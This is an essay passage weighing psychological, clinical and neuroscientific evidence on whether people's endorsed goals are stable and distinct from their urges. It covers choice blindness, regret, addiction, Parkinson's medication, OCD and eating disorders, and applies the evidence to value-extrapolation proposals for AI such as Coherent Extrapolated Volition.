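In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such reversals last. They altered people's answers about political issues in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. In both, their attitudes moved towards the false answers and the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

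Much of reflection consists of giving reasons, and this can firmly convince someone of a view they never held. If an interviewer misremembers Mara as a supporter of scrolling and asks her to explain why, she may come away with a firm opinion in its favor and reasons to support it.

Choice blindness is weaker evidence about goals that people have lived by for years. Someone can tick "agree" on a survey without having thought about the issue, but a vegetarian would presumably notice if her answers had been changed to support eating meat. The people who corrected the altered answers may have been those who already had a real view on the issue, although in the 2018 study people who were more involved in politics were no better at correcting them.

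The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the effect of order directly by asking professional philosophers to judge hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, and it also influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In a later experiment, making some philosophers wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effect. These philosophers had far more practice at reflection than most people. But the cases were puzzles on which thoughtful people feel torn, so order may matter much less for Mara's view of her phone.

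A study could combine the two lines of research by falsely telling people that they had adopted a principle, then showing them where their choices broke it. If they changed their choices as often as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did, the revisions would show mainly that people like to appear consistent with whatever they believe they said.

### Values over many years

Long-term studies of values provide more evidence of stability. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young adults in Italy for eight years, from about age 20 to 28, and found that most kept broadly the same ranking of values such as security, achievement and concern for others. Taciano Milfont and colleagues also found high stability over three years among adults in New Zealand.

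Stability can mean that people keep their positions relative to one another, or that each person keeps the same ranking of her own values. The first can hold even when everyone changes, for example if everyone comes to care more about security by the same amount. An extrapolation model requires the second. The values in these studies are also very general, so Mara could care about achievement for decades while changing her mind several times about whether novels have anything to do with it.

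People may underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate ten values. Some also rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. The difference was smaller among older participants but still present among those over 50.

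If the finding is right, Mara at 30 is a poor judge of how long her present ideals will last. But the finding comes from comparing some people's predictions with other people's memories, and memories can exaggerate change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the claim would be easier to believe with data on how much people actually change. Quoidbach and colleagues had provided such data for personality, using a survey that measured 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. They compared the two sets of ratings using a measure of agreement on which 1 would mean no change.

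| Personality ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Measured twice, about nine years apart | 0.52 |
| Now and as people remembered themselves ten years ago | 0.51 |
| Now and as people expected to be in ten years | 0.65 |

People's memories implied about as much change as the survey had recorded, while their predictions implied less. This supports the researchers' interpretation, but they did not run the same check for values.

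Predicting no change can also be sensible. If Mara thinks her concern for security is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best single guess is no change, even though she is sure it will move. To address this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They found the same pattern, though again not for values in particular.

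Later critics did have data that followed the same people over time, but the data were about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared 2,390 Americans' predictions with how satisfied they were nine years later. They concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Their figures for the amount of change support this, with 37.7 per cent accurate and 26.4 per cent expecting too much. But the other 35.9 per cent expected too little, so underestimating change was more common than overestimating it.

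Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that average satisfaction can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. They reanalysed the same survey person by person and found that people did underestimate how much their satisfaction would change. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in turn in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*.

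In the reanalysis, which addressed the better question, people underestimated change by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even this may be too high, because someone who is as satisfied as before might answer 7 in one survey and 8 in the next, which would count as change. Her predicted change is less affected by such random variation, because she gives her prediction and her current rating in the same sitting. The same problem affects the personality comparison. The evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is suggestive, and their values seem to change slowly enough that a forecast over a few years could still be useful.

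### Regretting restraint

Mara may come to judge a particular evening differently even if her values never change. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people who choose pleasure over duty feel guilty at first but soon get over it, while people who choose duty increasingly feel that they missed out. "Hyperopia" (long-sightedness) here means too much concern for the future.

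In a longer draft of the article, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week, and others recalled one from at least five years earlier. The participants rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
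| Regret at choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Sense of missing out, after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Guilt, after choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In another study, students who thought about last week's winter break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni looking back 40 years regretted their restraint more than either group of students did.

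These findings count against the assumption that people always endorse the patient option. If Mara spends an evening reading for her accountancy course instead of going to a party, she may approve of her choice the next day and regret it at 70. It isn't obvious which judgment should count. At 70 she knows how things turned out, but she may have forgotten how much she needed to pass, and she can regret missing the party only because she already has the career.

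The evidence has some weaknesses. The samples were small, and each person looked back over only one length of time, so the studies did not track how anyone's regret changed. Participants in the first study also picked which choice to recall. People probably forget most evenings they spent working, and the ones they remember after five years may be those when they missed something special. The researchers exclude temptations with severe long-term consequences, such as smoking or compulsive shopping, which are among the clearest examples of desires that people disown.

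Nobody seems to have repeated the 2006 studies directly, but a related effect has some support. *Remedying Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz, 2008) found that people who think about what they will regret in the distant future buy more pleasurable things and fewer practical ones. *Let Your Older Self Decide* (Kastner, 2014) largely replicated this in an online experiment in which people chose between an indulgent prize and a practical one. But when people rated how attractive the prizes were, the effect appeared only among those who generally focus on avoiding losses.

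Psychologists have also claimed that in the short run people regret what they did, and in the long run they regret what they failed to do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that three of Yeung and Feldman's 2022 studies supported this claim, though with weaker effects than the original research, and one did not.

If regret does shift in this way, it is a fairly predictable kind of drift. A designer could predict that Mara will become more lenient about her indulgences, but would still need a reason to prefer her judgment at 70 to her judgment the next morning, and the pattern of regret does not provide one.

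### Predicting which goals will satisfy

A prospective study of 185 students tested whether people can tell in advance which goals will be good for them. Each student listed three goals for the coming week, rated the reasons for pursuing them, and predicted how well progress would satisfy their psychological needs. A week later they reported how much satisfaction they had felt.

The students expected about as much satisfaction from goals they felt they had to pursue as from goals they wanted to pursue. The link between a goal's self-concordance and its predicted satisfaction was −.02, with a margin of error from −.12 to .07. But the more self-concordant goals turned out to be more satisfying, and students tended to underestimate how satisfying those goals would be.

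The students could say that they were pursuing a goal out of guilt, but they did not use this knowledge when they predicted how the week would feel. If Mara did the same, she would expect her accountancy course and her novels to be equally rewarding, and would discover the difference only by doing both. She may therefore learn more about some goals by trying them for a week than by spending that time reflecting on them.

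The study lost a third of the 288 students who started it because they dropped out, could not be matched to their earlier answers, or failed attention checks. It also measured satisfaction, which is different from endorsement. A student might find a week of caring for a sick relative unsatisfying and still endorse having spent it that way.

### Telling settling from drift and order effects

To tell the three outcomes apart, researchers would have to follow the same people through several rounds of reflection. They could ask participants to list some of their desires and say which they would rather not have, then randomly split them into two groups. Over several weeks, both groups would hear the same arguments about those desires, but in opposite orders. If people's views settle regardless of order, the difference between the groups should shrink towards zero. If their views depend on order,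 the difference should remain even after participants have stopped changing their minds.

Drift is harder to detect, because people's ratings vary a little even when their views stay the same. Suppose each of Mara's ratings misses her true view by a random amount, with a standard deviation of *s*. Suppose also that her true view takes a random step each month, with a standard deviation of *d*. The gap between two ratings that she gives *n* months apart then has a standard deviation of

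√(2*s*² + *nd*²)

If her view is fixed, *d* is zero, and the gap between her two answers is typically the same size after a day as after a decade. With *s* = 0.5, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.71. If *d* is also 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.87 after one month and 2.12 after 16 months. Researchers who ask people only twice can't tell whether the questionnaire is unreliable or people's views are changing, but they can if they ask several times at different intervals.

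Researchers would need a third group that answers the same questions without hearing any arguments, to separate the effects of reflection from those of getting older or having a bad month. To find out whether drift is predictable, they could derive a rule from half the participants' answers, such as "people become more lenient about past indulgences", and test it on the other half. A fourth group could see a few false records of their earlier answers. If their views returned to the original answers over the following months, that would suggest their views were settled.

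The researchers should also report results separately for different kinds of desire. Mara might quickly decide to keep her phone out of the bedroom but never settle on how much of her life to spend reading.

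## Cases in which patients reject their own desires

Mara's urge to scroll and her opinion of it have developed together for years, so it is hard to tell whether her opinion would change if the urge suddenly doubled or disappeared. Illness and medical treatment sometimes change an urge this abruptly. A drug can give someone a new urge or remove an old one, and researchers can then ask whether the person's opinion of it has changed too. Doctors also see the people who are most certain that they don't want to have the desires they have.

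### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how experiments on rats led them to abandon this view. They measured pleasure by watching the rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward areas never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sweet liquid in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

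Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull of a reward, or of anything that signals it, on attention and behaviour. Wanting differs from liking, which is the pleasure the reward gives. In an extreme demonstration of the difference, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever rats met a rod that gave painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

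In people, too, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they say they want rewards, including addictive drugs, but not how much they say they like them. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to care about getting one.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they reported that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried the two equally. They could hardly have rejected a desire they did not know they had, so asking people which desires they reject will miss some of the desires that motivate them.

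Wanting and liking do not correspond to base and deep goals. Mara might enjoy every minute of scrolling and still wish the urge would go away. A winter swimmer might dread the water and be proud of being drawn to it. The experiments show that the strength of a desire can change while the pleasure stays the same. To test the division claim, we also need to know what happens to a person's endorsement of the desire, which experiments on rats can't show.

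### Craving and choice in addiction

In their theory of addiction, Robinson and Berridge propose that taking a drug repeatedly, with breaks, makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to the drug and to reminders of it, and that this sensitisation can last for years after they stop. They argue that because dopamine affects wanting rather than liking, users' craving grows even if the drug gives them no more pleasure than before.

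In one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder over ten years came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory also explains why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended. It isn't meant to cover everyone who takes drugs, and only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

If the theory is right, people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict probably exist. A person's craving could grow for reasons unrelated to what they value, which would support the claim that urges and endorsed goals have different causes.

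Other researchers think that most addicted people choose to take drugs, often for reasons they accept. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, reports that most people who meet the criteria for addiction stop using illegal drugs by about age 30, usually without professional help. They tend to stop because of legal worries, money or a wish for their family's respect. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* adds that people use less when drugs cost more, and that small prizes for clean urine samples help them abstain. Some even go through withdrawal on purpose, planning to use the drug again once their lower tolerance makes it cheaper.

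Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, suggests that people who are stressed or miserable value a drug more because they expect it to help. Someone who drinks to get through a bad evening may regret the distress more than the drinking.

Robinson and Berridge reply that craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They compare craving to starvation. A starving person can refuse food once or many times, and may respond to threats and bribes, but few could refuse it every time. Recovering addicts face a long series of temptations, and a single failure may lead to a relapse. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, argue that the view of drug use as compulsive and the view of it as a choice are both partly right, but both mistaken.

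Much of this dispute is about whether people can control their drug use, which is a separate question from whether they endorse their desire for the drug. A woman who gives up cocaine when she has a baby evidently could stop. Heyman's figures don't show whether she hated the craving all along and finally had a strong enough reason to resist it, or was content with cocaine until it got in the way of being a mother.

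The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu challenge the evidence for disowned cravings more directly. *Pleasure and Addiction* reports their point that people have a strong motive to say they are helpless, because they would be blamed more if they admitted taking drugs for enjoyment. Some may even deceive themselves. This is a fair reason to distrust what people tell a doctor or a judge, especially since observers also tend to see a craving as alien to the person when they disapprove of the drug. But it doesn't show that the reports are false, because people who really do disown their cravings have the same motive to say so.

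### Urges that come with a prescription

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. Those that imitate it, called dopamine agonists, can cause impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to cause impulse-control disorders. *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018) pooled 14 studies that compared patients with healthy people. In three of them, no patient was taking an agonist or levodopa, the standard replacement drug. The table shows how many people in each group had an impulse-control disorder.

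| Untreated patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|
| 16.5% of 103 | 20.0% of 100 |
| 18.5% of 168 | 20.3% of 143 |
| 21.0% of 423 | 18.0% of 196 |

Across the pooled studies, untreated patients had almost the same odds of having such a disorder as healthy people (an odds ratio of 1.03, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 1.59). Treatment multiplied the odds by 2.46.

The large DOMINION study found impulse-control disorders in 17.1 per cent of patients taking agonists and 6.9 per cent of other patients, according to *Impulse control disorders in elderly Parkinson's patients* (2021). A study by Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues found higher rates because it counted everyone who had experienced a disorder by the end of five years of follow-up. The rates were 51.5 per cent among patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent among those who had not, according to The Pharmaceutical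 Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists*. Doctors decided who got the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But higher doses carried a higher risk, and the disorders resolved after patients stopped taking agonists, which is strong evidence that the drugs were responsible.

Some patients also crave the medicine itself. They take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get it. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like the drug more than other patients do.

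These cases are an unusual chance to see how people regard an urge that plainly came from outside them. In *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine patients who had developed a greatly increased sex drive. All nine thought their medication was the main cause, but six said the new desires were in keeping with their personal values. One woman wished she had had more sex earlier in her life. Only three clearly rejected the desires and wanted to overcome them.

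Tayim and colleagues conclude that most of the patients lacked insight. But their definition of insight includes seeing the condition as unnatural and sincerely wanting to reduce it, so a patient who approved of the new desires could not have had insight, however well she understood their origin. The patients' behavior is just as hard to interpret. Six had tried to cut down, but one of them did so only to please his wife. Another disliked life without his agonist so much that he would accept whatever came with taking it, which is closer to tolerating a side effect than to endorsing a desire.

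The sample may also overstate approval. Thirty-three patients had told clinicians or researchers about the problem, but most never took part, some because they were embarrassed. Larger studies provide little evidence of what patients think of their urges. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, surveyed 43 Swedish patients and found that 56 per cent had noticed the link with their medication themselves, but only 49 per cent had mentioned the behaviour to clinical staff. Patients might keep quiet out of shame or because they see nothing wrong.

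Tayim and colleagues interviewed each person once, while the urges were still present, so they can't say whether patients who approve of such urges come to reject them after stopping the drug. The six who approved might always have had relaxed views about sex. Alternatively, the drug might have changed their values directly, or they might have adjusted their values to fit what they now wanted. In the last two cases, their approval would have changed along with the urge.

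A drug that changed both a patient's desires and her judgment of them would be a serious problem for anyone who uses endorsement to decide which desires count. Suppose a pill made Mara love gambling and also made her think it was a fine way to live. Asking her whether she endorsed the urge would not be an independent check, because the pill would have affected her answer too. Her doctor could detect the change by asking her, before the first dose, what she would want done if the urge appeared. If she asked to be taken off the drug in that case, but a year later refused to stop, her judgment would have changed along with the desire. The doctor would still have to choose between her two answers, but she would have given the first before the drug affected her.

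The three patients who rejected their urges show that endorsement doesn't always follow. With only nine people, nobody can say how often it does.

### Urges that feel alien and urges that feel like one's own

Psychiatrists call an urge ego-dystonic if it feels alien to the person and ego-syntonic if it feels like part of them. The standard example of a disorder with ego-dystonic urges is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *Addiction as a brain disease revised* describes people who wash their hands until the skin is damaged, despite a conscious desire to do otherwise, and whose anxiety becomes unbearable if they try to resist. Their urge to wash looks more like Frankfurt's idea of a disowned desire than most addictions do, because they get no pleasure from washing, even secretly. Still, someone who rejects the washing, and perhaps the fear behind it, may fully endorse wanting the anxiety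 to stop.

By contrast, people with anorexia often endorse the desires that come with their disorder. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews evidence that they value the disorder, which makes them less willing to recover. A young woman quoted in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me* said that patients are treated for something they "either don't see as a problem or don't wanna get rid of".

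On Frankfurt's account, a patient with anorexia who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her drive to starve has made that drive her own. An extrapolation model that carried forward whatever people endorse would also carry forward that drive. Few doctors would treat her endorsement as decisive. They may think that the illness has distorted her judgement, and they may well be right, but they have to base that conclusion on something other than her endorsement, such as the danger to her life, what she valued before she fell ill, or what she is likely to think once she recovers.

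The contrast between the two disorders is less clear in individual patients. The people interviewed for *Externalizing your eating disorder* ranged from those who felt that anorexia was their identity to those who felt that it came from outside. Many had changed their minds during the illness, and some had felt that they had "become" anorexia when it was at its worst. Neither their weight nor the time since diagnosis predicted which view they held. Therapists sometimes encourage patients to think of the illness as separate from themselves, so a patient who calls it an outside force may have learned to see it that way in treatment. She may still be right, but this possibility makes her report weaker evidence that the desire was alien from the start.

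Some patients can't tell which desires are really theirs. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* discusses people who don't know whether a trait such as perfectionism belongs to them or to the disorder, and who worry about who they would be without it. The division claim allows for borderline cases, but these patients are the people best placed to tell the two kinds of goal apart, and they say they can't.

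### Feeling more oneself after brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain. Some people with severe OCD have the operation after other treatments have failed. If their compulsions were alien to them, they should feel more like themselves when the compulsions weaken.

*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes interviews in which many patients and their carers said that the patients felt more themselves with stimulation and could act more in line with their own desires. It also proposes that stimulation allows the self to "develop, emerge and flourish" rather than changing the patient's personality.

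People tend to credit any change for the better to the true self, so a patient who feels well for the first time in years might say "this is the real me" whether the treatment uncovered an old self or produced a new one. *Becoming more oneself?*, based on interviews with 18 patients, discusses how hard it is to define a change of personality in people with psychiatric disorders. Someone who has had OCD since childhood may have no earlier self to compare with the present one.

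de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience*, also interviewed 18 patients with OCD, and describe a detail that fits awkwardly with the idea that reflection reveals the deep self. After treatment, patients reported feeling more confident and doing things unreflectively. People with OCD often reflect a great deal, checking their own thoughts and doubting what they have just done. For them, being themselves may partly consist of thinking about themselves less.

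*Losing Meaning* notes that some patients deny having changed after stimulation, while their families insist that they have. Others accept that they have changed but say that the treatment restored the energetic person they used to be. Families can be wrong, and they may miss having a more dependent relative. But if stimulation can change how someone judges their own desires, the patient's account isn't conclusive either.

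### Drugs that quieten an appetite

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic) and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Many patients say the drugs silence "food noise". Following earlier work, *Food Noise* (Fernandes, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) defines this as persistent thoughts about food that a person finds unwanted or unpleasant and that may cause harm.

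Most of the patients quoted in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* describe the change as a relief. They felt "less obsessed", and one said she used to be "consumed by food". There are also hints of loss. One participant no longer looked forward to meals because she no longer thought about them, and another might forget to eat. The first remark could be a complaint or just a description, and the researchers report both remarks as part of a generally welcome reduction in thoughts about food.

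People who lose an urge tend to be glad that it has gone, while most of the Parkinson's patients whom Tayim and colleagues interviewed approved of the urge they had gained. People may approve of whatever desires they have at the time, which would explain both findings. Fernandes and colleagues remark that food noise has become more noticeable through its sudden absence, which suggests that some patients had not thought of it as an intrusion until it stopped. But people who take a drug for obesity usually want to eat less before they start, so their relief is better evidence that they had already rejected the urge than it would be if they had taken the drug unknowingly.

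Good measurements would help, but Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, found only two questionnaires designed to measure food noise, and neither has been shown to reliably detect the effects of treatment. If a questionnaire counts only unwanted thoughts, a patient's score could fall either because she thinks about food less or because she thinks about it as often as before but no longer minds.

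*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, a randomised trial published in 2025, measured craving and drinking separately in heavy drinkers. Its weekly comparisons included up to 48 people. Semaglutide reduced weekly craving more than a placebo did (estimated effect −0.39, margin of error −0.73 to −0.06). It also reduced the number of drinks people had on days when they drank (−0.41, −0.73 to −0.09). There was no evidence that they drank on fewer days, although such a small trial could have missed a modest change.

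If that result holds up, weaker craving may help people stop after two glasses without changing whether they open the bottle. They may open it for reasons other than craving, such as company or routine, and they may accept some of those reasons.

Results for related drugs are mixed. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 127 people took exenatide or a placebo. It reports that exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking days overall, but did among the 30 participants with obesity. In another trial, people taking dulaglutide were drinking about 29 per cent less than the placebo group after 12 weeks, according to *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*. It is also unclear why the drugs work when they do. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists weight loss, aversion caused by the treatment and changes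 in the brain's response to reward as possible explanations. The explanation matters because a drug that makes a drinker feel sick after one beer does not free them from a desire they reject in the way that a drug that stops the craving does.

### From patients to ordinary conflict

Mara takes no dopamine drugs and has no electrodes in her brain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge mostly when something interferes artificially with the dopamine system, as addictive drugs do. If so, an urge that no longer matches pleasure is a sign of a disturbed system, and we shouldn't expect such an urge to explain every evening spent on the phone.

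Robinson and Berridge see more continuity. They now think that some vulnerable people can become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug, and they cite brain scans in which reminders of these things produce unusually strong responses. They also describe experiments where rats were more attracted to a signal that led to food half the time than to one that always did. Mara's phone is similarly unpredictable, sometimes showing a message from a friend and sometimes nothing of interest. But rats approaching a food signal differ greatly from a woman who would rather be reading, and people who seek treatment for gambling are not typical gamblers.

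The survey of everyday desires in Würzburg supports the more cautious view. If ordinary unwelcome desires were mild versions of addictive craving, they should be stronger than other desires, but people's conflicting desires were no stronger than the rest.

The possible lesson from the Parkinson's patients is easier to apply to other people, because it doesn't depend on a rare mechanism. If a drug can change both a desire and the person's opinion of it, perhaps a new job, a new partner or a well-designed app can too. Mara might stop missing her phone after a month without a signal and decide that she never really liked it. Or she might get a job running a magazine's social media accounts and decide that social media was her vocation. In either case, we would learn more from what she had said before the change than from how sure she was afterwards.

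## What a model that extrapolates human values assumes about motivation

Suppose an AI has to make choices for Mara and can't keep asking her what she wants. If it copies what she does, it will hand her the phone every night. If it does whatever she says, it will follow her midnight instructions as readily as the ones she gives at breakfast. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed that an advanced AI should instead act on what people would want under better conditions.

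Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. On harder questions, the AI would have to imagine larger changes to Fred and predict what he would want after them. The table applies Yudkowsky's list of changes to Mara.

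| Change | What it could mean for Mara |
|---|---|
| Knowing more | She learns how badly she sleeps after scrolling |
| Thinking faster | She realises that she could read on the train and scroll at night |
| Being "more the people we wished we were" | The urge to scroll has less influence on her, because she wishes it did |
| Having "grown up farther together" | Her wishes develop through years of contact with other people |
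| Being "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | She decides whether the urge should count at all |

The AI would make such predictions for everyone and act only where the results agree. An entry on the online forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "coherent" refers to this restriction and doesn't mean that an extrapolated volition is bound to be coherent.

Asking what someone would want if they knew more and thought faster doesn't assume they have deep goals, since a person whose desires were all of one kind could still pick the wrong box. The model assumes a division between deep and base goals when it also considers who the person wishes they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing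 and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky would not trust a human friend to reason this way about Fred beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in each other's lives. He thinks even an AI should be much quicker to heed a warning from someone's distant future self than an instruction the present person can't understand.

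### Which parts of the division claim the proposal uses

The proposal depends most on people's endorsements staying stable as they reflect. Yudkowsky uses "spread" when the extrapolation could go many ways and "muddle" when a person's wishes contradict each other. If there is too much of either, the AI should not guess. Views that drift would therefore leave the AI with little to do, but should not lead it to do the wrong thing. Order effects are more dangerous because the AI could mistake their result for a settled view.

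The proposal also requires that Mara's deep goals do not depend on who is judging her. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer who chooses to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred is making a human judgement. He argues that the AI should consult everyone's judgements of this kind, not only the programmer's. The true-self experiments therefore count against relying on outside observers, which Yudkowsky did not propose.

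The proposal depends less on people's ability to sort their desires. It could give an impulse a little less weight or a lot less, so motives could lie along a continuum. But the AI would also ask whether Fred wants a given desire included at all, which is an awkward yes-or-no question for desires in the middle.

A model that extrapolates human values assumes that a person's judgement stays the same when an urge changes, not that urges and endorsed goals come from separate brain systems. The AI learns about Fred by imagining him with less hatred, but if his judgement follows his feelings, a Fred imagined with more hatred might be proud of the murder. Yudkowsky can justify choosing less hatred only by appealing to Fred's wish to hate nobody. If Fred's hatred had shaped that wish too, as a drug may have shaped some Parkinson's patients' opinions of their new urges, the AI would have no independent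 basis for the choice.

The model depends least on whether the wishes people endorse guide their behaviour. Fred's wish counts even if he always acts against it, although evidence that people act on such wishes in private would help to distinguish them from wishes people only claim to have.

Yudkowsky also assumes that people want to be better. He guesses that this wish exists in every culture, but calls the reasoning behind this guess "worthless". If only a fifth of people cared about being kind, the procedure could produce rules that the rest liked and the kind minority hated. The hope that people's wishes will agree is based partly on the idea that many conflicts come from factual errors, poor thinking and impulses that people would rather not have. When the procedure combines people's wishes, two groups' hatreds of each other cancel out, while the goodwill of Gandhi and Martin Luther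 King adds up.

That is plausible for many hatreds, but people also disown desires that aren't hostile. Jim, who lived among racists, wished he could stop feeling drawn to equality. Taking his wish at face value would make him more hostile to other groups.

The regress that troubled Frankfurt also arises here, because judging Mara by the standards of a wiser Mara requires a definition of "wiser". Yudkowsky proposes starting with the present Mara, asking what she would count as wisdom if she knew more, putting the same question to the slightly wiser person who results, and continuing until the answers stop changing. This avoids circularity, but the answers may never stop changing, or may stop at a point that depends on the first few steps.

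### What the psychology of motivation seemed to show

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed research on motivation and concluded that nobody could simply write human values into an AI, because values are complex and people don't know their own. They cite the choice-blindness experiment with photographs of faces, and a patient whose surgeons had disconnected his brain hemispheres. Researchers showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the command, and when they asked why he got up, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that people learn about their own desires much as they learn about other people's, and are often wrong.

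Muehlhauser and Helm recommend extrapolation, in which an AI would aim at the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. Their examples are Mary, who wants cake and wishes she didn't, and Ryan, who lost his desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. They hope that extrapolated values would be simpler and more consistent than present ones, and perhaps more alike from person to person.

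Their evidence supports the problem better than the solution. If the patient could invent a reason for getting up, Mary could be wrong about why she wants to be rid of her craving, or even about whether she does. Wishes about desires are no easier to observe than the desires themselves. The research they review also gives no reason to expect people's values to become simpler on reflection. Mara might start with a vague preference for books and end with 15 exceptions to it.

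### Throwing a desire out or letting it change

Muehlhauser and Helm describe two rather different procedures. In their main proposal, people reach "reflective equilibrium" by adjusting their particular desires and their general views about what to want to fit each other, until nothing needs changing. Any desire can change, including Mary's wish to be rid of her craving.

Muehlhauser and Helm later suggest that the brain's model-based, or planning, system may contain a "hidden" utility function that scores every outcome consistently. They think people would not endorse the habit system's valuations on reflection, so researchers could extract this function and disregard those valuations. Yudkowsky's proposal could also exclude some desires, but it allows knowledge and thought to change any of them. The AI would determine which desires a person wants included before working out what that person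 wants overall.

Suppose Mara says that her urge to scroll should not count. If the AI discards the urge immediately, nothing she learns later can bring it back. If it keeps the urge and lets her reflect, she may discover that scrolling is how she stays in touch with old friends, and that she wanted to stop mainly because her parents disapproved of screens. She might then drop her objection and keep scrolling.

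Jim's case is a strong argument for letting desires change. He disowns his sympathy for other races, so a procedure that discarded whatever he disowned would remove it at the start. If he kept that sympathy while he learned more about the people his neighbours despise, he might come to endorse it.

The argument for discarding desires is that an urge can interfere with reflection. Fred's hatred led him to find a respectable reason to kill Steve, and if he kept the hatred, it could lead him to find more. As a compromise, the AI might imagine people calm enough not to feel an urge but still let them consider what it is good for, although calm people may underrate what they are giving up.

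These procedures depend on different evidence. Throwing desires out requires people to sort them correctly before they have reflected much, which would be a serious problem if motives form a gradient with no gap. Letting desires change can work on a gradient, but only if reflection reaches the same result by different routes. Under Muehlhauser and Helm's suggestion about the planning system, disregarding habits would also keep some desires that people reject and lose some that they endorse, because habits and plans don't match disowned and endorsed desires.

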